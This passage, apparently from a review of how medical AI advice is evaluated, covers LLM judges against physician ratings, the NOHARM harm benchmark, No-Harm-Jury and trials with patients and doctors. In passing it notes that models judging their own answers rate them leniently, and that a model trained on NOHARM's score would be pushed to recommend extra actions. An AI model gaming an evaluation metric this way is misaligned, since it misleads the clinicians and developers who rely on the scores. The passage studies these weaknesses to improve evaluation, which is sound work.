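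The disagreement was not only over ties. The panel must have missed the physicians' favourite on at least one quality, because a judge that put the favourite first on every quality would have at least 15 of the 30 pairs right. GPT-5.5 also rated its own answers highly, especially for accuracy and usefulness, but the physicians placed it clearly last for accuracy, with a margin of −21.1 points.

The physicians' verdicts are themselves an unreliable standard, because the physicians agreed only weakly with each other. When two of them compared the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for ease of checking. The judges and most of the physicians saw the answers without citations, which probably made the sources harder to judge.

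Length may have influenced the physicians too. On completeness, Claude's margin was +16.1 points when its answer was longer and −39.1 when it was shorter. Judges and physicians agreed most on completeness, and both tended to prefer longer answers. A judge that agrees with clinicians may therefore still have a length bias, because the clinicians may share it.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it contacted finished the evaluation. None of the researchers works for the company, and during the analysis the statistician did not know which system was which. OpenEvidence also won among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on a separate set of HealthBench questions. Even so, questions from its own users may suit its product, so the size of its lead is less certain than the finding that the judges had difficulty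 ranking the other three systems.

### Short answers, and knowing when not to grade

Judges came much closer to physicians on the German flashcards. Each card has a gap to fill, and Philipp and colleagues' physicians could see the card's own answer when they marked the models' short answers as correct or incorrect. Ten physicians marked the answers to the same 200 questions. The researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and the kappa averaged 0.709.

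The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the majority view of all ten physicians. GPT-5.4 Mini came second at 0.616, and the two smallest models reached only 0.444 and 0.327. For comparison, physicians' own agreement with the majority view was 0.709. Pairs of physicians agreed less, with an average kappa of 0.612, because a majority view is less affected by one person's unusual verdicts.

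Physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini could abstain too but never did in 19,000 verdicts each. Seven of the nine judges abstained at most 0.51% of the time.

Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the answers in the shared set and marked none of them as uncertain. A model may have less reason to abstain than a neurologist faced with a question about childbirth, but developers sometimes propose letting a judge handle routine cases and pass the doubtful ones to a clinician. That works only if the judge can identify the doubtful cases, and Gemini's abstentions would not have flagged any of the answers on which it disagreed with the physicians.

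### Agreement depends on the criterion

A single agreement figure can hide large differences between criteria. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on each criterion for medical second opinions on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Six physicians scored the opinions from 0 to 3 on criteria such as factual accuracy, management and safety. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers adjusted its instructions for each criterion and then tested it on held-out cases.

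| Criterion | Average gap between judge and physician (points) |
|---|---|
| Management | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.63 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 |

On a four-level scale, a gap of more than a point on safety is serious. The gap was 1.00 with the best of the starting instructions, so the adjustment did not help. The scores for the final conclusion are worse than random guesses, which would miss by at most 1.5 points on average. That criterion combined clarity, the correct diagnosis, use of evidence and suitable caution, which may be too much for a single score.

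The figures are rough because they look like averages of only six or nine physician ratings per criterion, and they include a penalty that may reflect replies without a usable score. They still matter because Bokov and colleagues used this judge to grade 3,040 second opinions and concluded that models were weakest at reaching a final conclusion, the criterion on which the judge was least accurate. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the eight models it graded, and it came second.

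Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria for assessing clinical advice in Rwanda. The best judges matched the clinicians on only four. Some judges were consistently too harsh and others too lenient, and the judges did worse with text in Kinyarwanda, the national language. A developer who relied on a judge's overall agreement with clinicians would not know which criteria it scored reliably.

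### Whether a panel does better

A panel improves on a single judge only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and its errors look like firm conclusions because the judges are unanimous.

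Recent results are closer to the second case. Feng and colleagues' panel did worse than two of its three members. Philipp and colleagues tried many combinations, and the best five-model panel had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. They chose that panel for its performance on the same 200 questions, so even this tiny gain is probably overstated. Williams and colleagues also found only a limited improvement from combining judges.

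*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a similar problem with a safety question. Four judges decided whether answers handled uncertainty properly when important facts were missing. On the 50 items that clinicians also graded, all four judges passed more answers than the stricter clinician did, and taking a majority vote did not correct this. Passing an answer only when all four judges passed it looked better, but 50 items are too few to be sure.

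*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, however, cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large model did. A panel may help most when its members are individually weak and come from different developers.

### Why some tests report much higher agreement

Several tests of LLM judges have found excellent agreement with clinicians. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed models for particular care in an emergency department, and a panel of three judges decided whether each model gave in. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel rated health assistants' conversations on six qualities. The table compares these tests with the studies above. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

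| Test | Question for the judge | Measure | Judges and clinicians | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SycoEval-EM* | Did the model give in? | Kappa | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Is this short answer correct? | Kappa with majority view | 0.33–0.69 | 0.71 |
| *PatientAgentBench* | How good is this conversation? | Within one point | 79–93% | 63–93% |
| Feng and colleagues | Which answer is better? | Tau for judges, weighted kappa for physicians | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.09–0.38 |
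| DeLucia and colleagues | Is something important missing? | AUC | 0.49–0.66 | – |

The narrowness of the task explains part of the gap. A judge can usually tell from the conversation whether a model agreed to a patient's demand, and needs little medical knowledge to do so. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did even simpler tasks, such as extracting the diagnoses and next steps from an answer. One clinician checked its work, and it achieved an F1 of at least 0.97 on each task. A judge could probably list the actions in answer C just as reliably, but deciding that a vital action is missing is a different skill.

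Even in a narrow task, a judge can overlook a rare category. The two clinicians in *SycoEval-EM* thought the model had avoided the issue in 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations. The panel never used that label and classed more conversations as appropriate refusals than either clinician did, so it may have credited evasive models with appropriate refusals.

Criteria written by clinicians probably explain another part, because they supply medical knowledge that the judge would otherwise need. MedRealMM's judges had such criteria and agreed well with physicians. In the German study, the physicians had a similar reference in the single expected answer on each flashcard.

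DeLucia and colleagues' checklist tests also suggest that judges grade better with physicians' criteria, but they don't prove it. On MedExpert, the judges wrote and applied their own criteria, and their AUC was 0.50 to 0.51. On HealthBench, they used the physicians' criteria, and their AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. The HealthBench test was flawed because GPT-4.1 had created the labels by applying the same criteria, so the judges were largely repeating its work. The physicians' criteria did make the three judges more consistent with each other, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77. A fair test would need clinicians to label the answers independently and the same judge to grade them with and without the physicians' criteria.

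General criteria help less. Bokov and colleagues gave their judge a definition of safety and a description of each score, but its scores were still off by more than a point on average.

The choice of statistic can make agreement look stronger than it is. *PatientAgentBench* counts two ratings as agreeing if they are within one point. On a five-point scale, two people choosing at random would agree by this definition 52% of the time, and two people who gave only 4s and 5s would always agree. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study were within one point of each other in 74% to 77% of comparisons, although their weighted kappas were no higher than 0.38. The 79% agreement on clinical safety in *PatientAgentBench*, the lowest rate among its six qualities, is therefore compatible with substantial disagreement.

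Li and colleagues give two more examples. In one study, raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of 0.59. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts differ, because almost any verdict will agree with one of theirs. The choice of cases also affects measured agreement, and MedRepBench's judge was checked on a balanced and partly filtered set.

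How often clinicians agree with each other may matter as much as any of these, since a judge can't consistently match clinicians who disagree. Judges did best in *SycoEval-EM*, where two clinicians almost always agreed, and far worse in Feng and colleagues' study, where physicians often differed. When clinicians often disagree, agreeing with them as often as they agree with each other can be a low standard for a judge. In *PatientAgentBench*, the panel's helpfulness scores were within one point of clinicians' scores 80% of the time, compared with 63% between clinicians, but these rates provide little evidence that either was right.

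But some of the judges' failures can't be attributed to disagreement between individual physicians. Averaging hundreds of comparisons cancels much of that noise, and GPT-5.5's last place for accuracy was statistically clear. A judge that ranked it much higher was wrong by the physicians' collective standard.

### Checking a judge before using it

A judge that ranks answers sensibly may still be too strict or too lenient. The direction is hard to predict, and no fixed correction would suit all three of the following studies. The judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* were more lenient than the stricter clinician. In MedRealMM, judges marked fewer criteria as met than physicians did. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) also found that a three-model panel generally agreed well with doctors but was consistently stricter.

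The inpatient study dealt with this by comparing its panel's scores with 300 scores from expert panels and adjusting its own to match. Such a sample has to come from the task being evaluated, since Bokov and colleagues' results show that a judge can grade management adequately but safety poorly. It also has to include enough unsafe answers. If only five of 300 answers omit an urgent referral, a judge that misses all five can still agree with the clinicians on 98% of the sample.

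## Counting harmful and missing actions in consultation advice

A judge that agrees with clinicians on 98% of answers can still miss every urgent omission, and a model's average score can also hide dangerous answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and clinicians score every answer from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (excellent). The first model gets a 4 on every answer, for an average of 4.00. The second gets 65 fours, 30 fives and five ones, for an average of 4.15, so it ranks higher even though five of its answers could hurt someone.

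Published results follow the same pattern. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a *Nature* study in which Google's health agent beat Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used language models to rate the harm in answers to three sets of medical questions. MedMCQA had the lowest average harm of the three sets but also the most answers in the worst band.

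An evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring each action separately, according to how much harm the patient would suffer from receiving it or going without it.

### How NOHARM built its cases and lists of actions

The most thorough benchmark of this kind is NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine). Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024. In each, a primary care doctor wrote a question about a patient, and a specialist read the patient's records and replied.

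Three physicians sampled consultations from ten frequently consulted specialties and picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. To protect the patients, they rewrote the cases, changing details that did not affect the advice, such as exact ages and laboratory values. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and 61% needed small changes to the recommendations or extra information. A case entered the benchmark only if all its reviewers approved it. The final set has 100 cases, ten per specialty.

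The team also made ten variants of each case by adding details that should not change the advice. This gives 1,100 test items. Results on variants of the same case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85), so by the usual statistical correction the items carry about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated cases.

Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for every case, 17,278 in all. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case, and physicians checked that each was plausible. Three physicians per case, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action without seeing each other's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

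### The nine-point scale

The raters judged whether an action's expected benefit to the patient outweighed its expected harm. A rating of 7 or more means the answer should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the answer should not recommend it, so including it is an error of commission. The severity of an error is the distance of the action's rating from 5.

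| Rating | What is an error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Neither | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If they gave an action 9, 9 and 8, it counts as moderate. This rule stops one unusually strict physician from making an error count as severe, but it also misses some truly severe errors. If each physician recognised a truly severe omission 90% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would recognise it only 73% of the time.

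Wu and colleagues report that the raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But they counted ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, even though one of those raters considered the omission mild and another severe. The figure is therefore good evidence that the raters agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how much each action mattered.

The main score is a severity-weighted F1, which combines these two quantities:

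precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all listed actions recommended

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions on the list

An action that the answer only partly covers earns half credit. The weights of 1, 8 and 24 came from a search for values that kept the ranking of systems stable, not from a finding that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

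### The anaemia answers on this scale

The ratings here are invented, because the 62-year-old man with iron deficiency anaemia is not a NOHARM case. Suppose all three physicians rate referral for endoscopy 9, iron tablets 8, and a coeliac blood test and a stool test 7 each. The appropriate actions then have a total weight of 24 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 34. Suppose the list also includes telling him that he needs no endoscopy, rated 1.

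| Answer | Precision | Recall | Weighted F1 | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rules out endoscopy) | 8/32 = 0.25 | 8/34 ≈ 0.24 | 0.24 | One omission, one commission |
| B (camera test and supplements) | 1.00 | 32/34 ≈ 0.94 | 0.97 | None |
| C (iron tablets only) | 1.00 | 8/34 ≈ 0.24 | 0.38 | One omission |

Answer C scores only 0.38 here, compared with 0.67 on an ordinary F1. An answer with all four appropriate actions, as in the 2025 British advice, scores 1.00 instead of losing marks for the two extra tests.

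The unanimity rule can change these results considerably. If one physician rated the referral 8 instead of 9, its weight would fall from 24 to 8. Answer C's score would rise to 0.62, and the answer would no longer contain a severe error.

The score also depends on which actions the list includes. If the list omitted "no endoscopy needed", answer A would score 0.38, the same as answer C. Similarly, the right medicine at a dangerous dose might get half credit unless the list included the overdose as a separate action.

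### How often the advice could cause severe harm

In work revised in 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error. The clinical tools did better than the general-purpose models.

The team also scored a control that recommended nothing, which had a severe error in 37% of cases. Every system did better, but this is a low standard. Recommending nothing can only produce errors of omission, so about 63 of the 100 cases had no action whose omission all three physicians considered severe. If all the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it made one in about two-thirds of the cases where a severe omission was possible (24.6 ÷ 37).

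Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, partly because of how the lists were composed. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 31 models, omissions were 76.6% of the models' severe errors and 63.9% of those made by a control that picked actions at random. The models left out vital actions more often than chance would explain, but the gap is smaller than the 80% figure suggests. Among harmful errors of all severities, 50.2% were omissions.

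In the earlier version, counting errors also gives a different result from counting cases. The two worst models, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, while the control that only reassured the patient made 29. Yet every model had severe errors in fewer cases than the control did, so the worst models' errors must have been concentrated in fewer cases. A developer could therefore describe either of these models as better or worse than the control, depending on whether they counted cases or errors.

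Even the best systems in that version were weak on completeness, the share of cases in which a system recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. The top system, a clinical tool called LiSA 1.0, scored 67.1%, and o3 mini scored 28.2%.

Scores on MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, did not correlate significantly with safety or completeness, so they are a poor guide to whether a model will leave out something vital. They correlated only with restraint, the tendency to avoid actions of uncertain value. Two general AI benchmarks correlated with safety at 0.61 and 0.64, so each leaves about 60% of the variation in safety between models unexplained.

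Ten internal medicine physicians also answered 30 of the cases, using ordinary reference sources but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. Specialists wrote the original advice, so these generalists were working outside their fields. The 2026 revision adds a randomised study of whether an AI assistant improves physicians' plans.

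The instructions given to a model also affect its score. Wu and colleagues tested the systems without instructions and with a prompt that asked for a complete plan in about 200 or 500 words. General-purpose models reached their best scores only with the prompt, but the clinical tools did not need it. A patient who pastes a report into a chatbot is unlikely to write such a prompt, so the scores without instructions probably better reflect the advice patients receive.

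Having a second model review the advice sometimes reduced harm. The gains depended on a strong model making the final revision. Models did better when reviewing another model's answer than their own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Models from different companies seem to leave out partly different things.

### The automatic grader

Physicians rated the actions in advance, and an LLM judge identifies which of them appear in each free-text answer. Gemini 3 Flash first extracts the actions from an answer and marks each item on the case's list as fully, partly or not addressed. Gemini 3.5 Flash then reviews the matches and corrects mistakes.

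To check the grader, three physicians labelled 1,410 actions in the same way. The grader's average weighted kappa with the physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between the physicians. Replacing the reviewing model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the result (0.816 and 0.801).

NOHARM's judge has an easier task than the judges that DeLucia and colleagues asked to spot incomplete answers. The physicians' ratings already identify the vital actions, so the judge only has to recognise them when they are worded differently, such as "a camera test" for endoscopy.

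The kappa is therefore evidence that the matching is reliable, but it does not test the list itself. It also averages over all actions, while the headline harm rate depends on the few severe ones, so a grader could match routine blood tests well and still misread an urgent referral.

A Gemini judge might rate Gemini's answers too highly. Wu and colleagues compared several judges and found that those from Google and Anthropic gave OpenAI's models the highest ratings, which is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind.

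They also guarded against leaked test questions by publishing 30% of the cases and keeping 70% private. Two systems they built to exploit the public cases scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed that gap.

### Implied advice, academic practice and counselling

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is very strict and often marks advice as missing when an answer only implies it. Answer B tells the man to ask his doctor about a camera test, so a strict grader might count the referral as only partly covered. If the referral received half credit, answer B's recall would fall from 0.94 to 0.59 and its weighted F1 from 0.97 to 0.74.

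Whether this strictness is fair depends on the reader. A doctor who reads "refer to gastroenterology for iron deficiency anaemia" will expect an endoscopy to follow, so counting the endoscopy as missing exaggerates the danger. A patient may not know what the specialist is supposed to look for, so NOHARM's rule is closer to the real risk when patients read the advice without a doctor.

The ratings also reflect the habits of specialists at academic medical centres. The team assigned reviewers from different institutions, which reduces the influence of any single hospital but not of academic medicine or American practice as a whole. British and American guidance differ on whether the anaemic man needs a stool test before referral. A British panel might therefore rate the test 7 and an American panel 5, giving the same answer different scores.

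Wu and colleagues told the raters to consider only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on the health system. Many wasteful tests therefore fall in the uncertain range, where they barely affect the score. If an answer recommended all four appropriate actions for the anaemic man and six tests of uncertain value, its weighted F1 would still be 0.97. If the same answer left out the referral, its score would fall to 0.43. A developer training a model on this score would have good reason to make it recommend more actions. The team tested a penalty for long answers, but it hardly changed the ranking.

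Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, such as telling the patient which symptoms need urgent attention. Wu and colleagues think models and general physicians may treat these steps as outside their role, even when the instructions ask for them. Rankings stayed broadly the same when the team excluded one category of action at a time, so the choice of categories does not explain why some systems did better. The share of omissions might not stay above 80%, however, because excluding a category could remove a similar number of errors from every system without changing the rankings.

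Most of these objections suggest that NOHARM overstates how often advice would hurt someone, but the unanimity rule and the gaps in the lists tend to lower its rates. Wu and colleagues say that the rates describe potential harm in a selected set of cases if a clinician followed the advice as though it were complete, rather than estimating how many patients would be injured.

### How a written consultation differs from a report

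In one published NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and medicines to reduce the reaction.

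The case gives the model a diagnosis, a treatment history, the patient's wishes and a precise question. A person who uploads a laboratory report may supply none of these. The NOHARM team added information to some cases to make them clear enough to answer. The benchmark therefore tests what a model recommends when it has most of the facts, and provides little evidence about whether the model would notice that a report left out the man's age or medication.

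The consultations also cover different problems from those in routine reports. They mostly concern patients who were not acutely ill but whose doctors were puzzled enough to ask a specialist. Many flagged results on a routine panel are trivial, and the most likely mistake with those may be ordering an unnecessary test or needlessly scaring the patient. Omissions might therefore account for a smaller share of the harm from advice on routine reports than they do in NOHARM, though nobody has yet applied its method to a representative set of reports.

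The benchmark's cases were also text only, so they do not test whether a model can read a photographed table. Its method is the most reusable part. A team could take real diagnostic reports, add the patient's age, sex and history, and have specialists rate a list of possible next steps for each one.

### No-Harm-Jury: five models rate seven kinds of harm

Having physicians rate 4,249 actions is expensive. In 2026, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed having language models judge harm directly. They had a small model, Ministral-14B, answer 3,000 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, whose questions are about research abstracts. Removing empty replies left 2,849 answers.

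Five models, which they call jurors, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm:

- **Informational:** false, outdated or incomplete medical information
- **Social:** stereotyping or unequal care
- **Psychological:** needless anxiety, blame or false reassurance
- **Autonomy:** restricting the patient's choices
- **Economic:** unnecessary tests or costs
- **Privacy:** unsafe handling of personal data
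- **Epistemic:** promoting pseudoscience or displacing medical expertise

The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind of harm. If any median reaches 0.4, it labels the answer "Critical". This rule is sensible because low scores for other kinds of harm can't offset a high one. The system gave this label to 13.4% of MedQA answers, 9.0% of MedMCQA answers and 2.9% of PubMedQA answers.

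No physician has checked these labels, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa leave that to future work. As supporting evidence, they report that answers about patients were flagged more often than answers about research abstracts. We would expect this difference from a working system, but also from one that only reacted to clinical language.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's own example of a Critical answer may be a false alarm. The question describes a 14-year-old girl back from Indonesia with fever, a faint rash and an enlarged liver and spleen, and asks for the most likely organism. Ministral-14B named the bacterium that causes typhoid fever. They call the case a textbook presentation of typhoid, yet four of the five jurors scored the answer 0.5 or higher for informational harm, mainly because it did not discuss other diagnoses. One of the four returned unfilled template text instead of a reason.

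Using the median limits the effect of one or two unreliable jurors, but here most of the jury apparently made the same mistake. The median can also exclude a correct judgment. If only two of the five jurors counted the missing referral in answer C, the median would not reflect it.

The threshold adds to the uncertainty because the jurors' instructions described a score between 0.2 and 0.5 as "acceptable", but the system treats 0.4 as Critical. Ministral-14B also served on the jury that judged its own answers, and was the most lenient of the five.

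Omissions get little attention. The developers wrote a question about them for the informational category but left it out of the standard prompt. Jurors could still consider incomplete information, as they did in the typhoid case, where they objected to something not requested in the question. The method may be a way to choose answers for clinicians to review. Its percentages are not evidence of how often medical advice is harmful until physicians have checked a sample that includes answers it did not flag.

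### A missed lactate result

A study of false statements can miss an important omission, as a laboratory example shows. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave models 20 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One task was to analyse the laboratory findings and explain what they meant given the patient's symptoms.

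A patient with adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer, had a markedly raised lactate level, which can be a sign that the body's tissues are short of oxygen. The model's answer did not mention this laboratory result. Kim and colleagues describe the omission as an alarming failure to prioritize a critical result.

The example is one answer from an unnamed model, and the models in the study are now old, so it cannot show how often current models miss critical results. It does show that a model can fail before it gives any advice, because a model that doesn't mention the lactate cannot tell the patient or doctor to act on it.

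Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked hallucinations in the answers and rated the risk of each from 0 (none) to 5 (could cause severe harm or death). The categories cover unsupported, contradictory and incorrect statements, but have no separate category for omissions. When GPT-4o left a patient's earlier stomach bypass out of another case summary, one annotator called the bypass crucial to the diagnosis and filed the omission under "Other Unsupported". Two others reviewing the same answer marked problems with its timeline instead.

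Overall agreement between annotators was low, at 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the risk on an overlap index from 0 to 1. For the laboratory task, reported hallucination rates ranged from 0.25% to 18.7%, depending on the model. Even a rate near zero would not be very reassuring if annotators had no consistent way to record omissions such as a missing lactate.

### Different definitions of harm

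The three studies of harm ask different questions and give the decision to different people.

| | Wu and colleagues | Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as harm** | Medical harm from doing or omitting a listed action | Seven kinds, including cost and privacy | Misleading medical content, rated by risk |
| **Who decides** | Three physicians per case | Five language models | Seven medically trained annotators |
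| **Omissions** | Counted separately | Specific question left out of the prompt | No category of their own |
| **Worst level** | All three physicians rate the error severe | Median score of at least 0.7 | Could cause severe harm or death |

Answer C advises only iron tablets. NOHARM would record a severe omission if all three physicians rated the missing referral 9, but an annotator looking for hallucinations could pass the answer because everything in it is true.

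NOHARM scores actions but not the diagnosis that accompanies them, so an answer that told the anaemic man he almost certainly had bowel cancer could get full marks if its recommendations were right. No-Harm-Jury's psychological category is meant to catch this kind of needless alarm. Checkup2Action's automatic scores also did not penalise unjustified diagnoses, and they rose when GPT-5.1 was free to make them.

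These differences make it impossible to rank harm rates from separate studies. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a physician-led review by Draelos and colleagues that found unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of real patients' questions. That range overlaps with NOHARM's 2.9% to 24.6%, but the two studies used different questions, graders and definitions of "unsafe". Changing the rule for omissions could move a model from one end of either range to the other.

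## Trials and clinic studies of people using the advice

Good advice helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Suppose the 62-year-old man with iron deficiency anaemia types his results into a chatbot. He has to include his age and sex, the model has to recommend looking for bleeding, and he has to understand that this matters most and then make the appointment. If the chances of these four steps are 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%, each assuming that the previous steps went well, he gets the right care 52% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). Wording the advice so that 95% of people understood it would raise this to 62%, whereas a model that gave the right advice 95% of the time would raise it only to 55%.

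The percentages are invented, but they show why a score for written answers may not predict what happens to patients. Most benchmarks test only the second step. Studies with users can test the others and help separate mistakes in the answer from mistakes in how people asked for it, read it or followed it.

### Doctors writing plans with GPT-5.4

The randomised study attached to NOHARM tested whether AI helps doctors write better plans for the benchmark's cases. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians write plans for six cases each, 606 in all. Nearly all of them worked in internal, family or emergency medicine.

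Each physician handled two cases with internet search and reference works but no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked, including commercial clinical AI products. In this crossover design, each physician serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill matter less. A physician who sees a thorough AI answer early may write fuller plans afterwards without help, so Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions to limit this effect.

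The physicians received nearly the same instructions as the models, and the same automatic grader scored both sets of plans. The physicians' plans scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone.

Physicians messaged GPT-5.4 in only 222 (about 55%) of the 404 cases in which they were allowed to use AI, and they sent an average of 1.8 messages in those 222 cases. Sending more messages was not associated with a better plan. The gap between plans written with and without AI was larger when Wu and colleagues grouped the plans by whether physicians actually used AI, rather than by whether they were allowed to. That comparison is weaker evidence, because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or had harder cases.

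The chat records also show that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have produced a higher score than either achieved alone.

That last result probably overstates how well the combination would work in practice, because NOHARM's score barely penalises extra tests of uncertain value. A physician may also have had a good reason to reject a suggestion, or may have considered advice about warning signs too obvious to write down. The study measured the quality of written plans, and no patient received the care they described.

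### Members of the public with medical scenarios

People without medical training have more trouble using a model's knowledge. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home.

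When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group.

The models could identify the relevant conditions, so most of the failures to identify them arose in the conversation, where people left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. But even with the full scenario, the models chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time, and better communication alone could not have fixed those errors.

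Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures that occurred with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as MedImageEdu, in which a language model plays the patient.

The three models are now old, and the participants were only imagining an illness. Uploading a diagnostic report might prevent some of the mistakes, because it gives the model the exact results. People could still leave out their age, symptoms or medication.

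### Simplified reports

Trials with real reports have mostly tested how well language models explain them. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated how well they understood the reports on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.16 for the original reports and 4.04 for the simplified ones.

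Such a rating measures how well people think they understand, which may not match how well they do. The evidence about patients is also limited relative to the number of reports. Only eight of the studies enrolled patients, 330 in all, and only two randomly assigned them to receive a simplified or standard report.

Studies that test readers with questions give mixed results. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, participants read original documents or versions simplified by ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

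| Document | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| CT report | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| MRI report | 53.7 | 80.3 |
| Pathology report | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| All five document types | 62.2 | 82.2 |

The gain for pathology reports, which describe tissue samples, was not statistically significant. Even with the simplified version, readers got nearly four in ten questions wrong.

Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, found a much smaller benefit. They recruited 803 people online and randomly assigned them to read either one brain MRI report or a simplified version of it. The average quiz score was 5.61 out of 7 with the original and 5.78 with the simplified version, or about one extra correct answer for every six readers.

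Readers of the original already got 80% of the questions right, which left little room for improvement. Most participants had a university degree, and the average score on a separate test of radiology terms was 8.2 out of 10. The result may therefore underestimate the benefit for people who find medical text difficult.

Anxiety was almost the same in the two groups (3.24 with the simplified report and 3.23 with the original). Alarifi and colleagues conclude that clearer language may not be enough to relieve worry without clinical context or reassurance. But the participants were reading a report about a stranger's brain, so the study can't show how patients would react to their own results.

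In a Munich trial (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2025), 200 patients who had a CT scan because of cancer received either the original report or an automatically simplified one. Patients took an average of two minutes to read the simplified report, compared with seven for the original, and found it much easier to read. They knew which version they had, which may have influenced their ratings. The shorter reading time also doesn't show that they remembered the important finding.

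A reader can also fully understand a simplified report and still be misled if the text is wrong. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* warns that simplified versions may lose clinical detail or fail to convey a radiologist's uncertainty. A good trial therefore needs quizzes to test whether readers understand the text and clinicians to check whether it is accurate.

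Alabed and colleagues estimated an overall error rate of 7.2% in simplified reports, based on 13 studies. The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 1.5%), based on only two studies. At that rate, if a hospital sent out 10,000 simplified reports, about 90 would contain an error that could matter to the patient's care.

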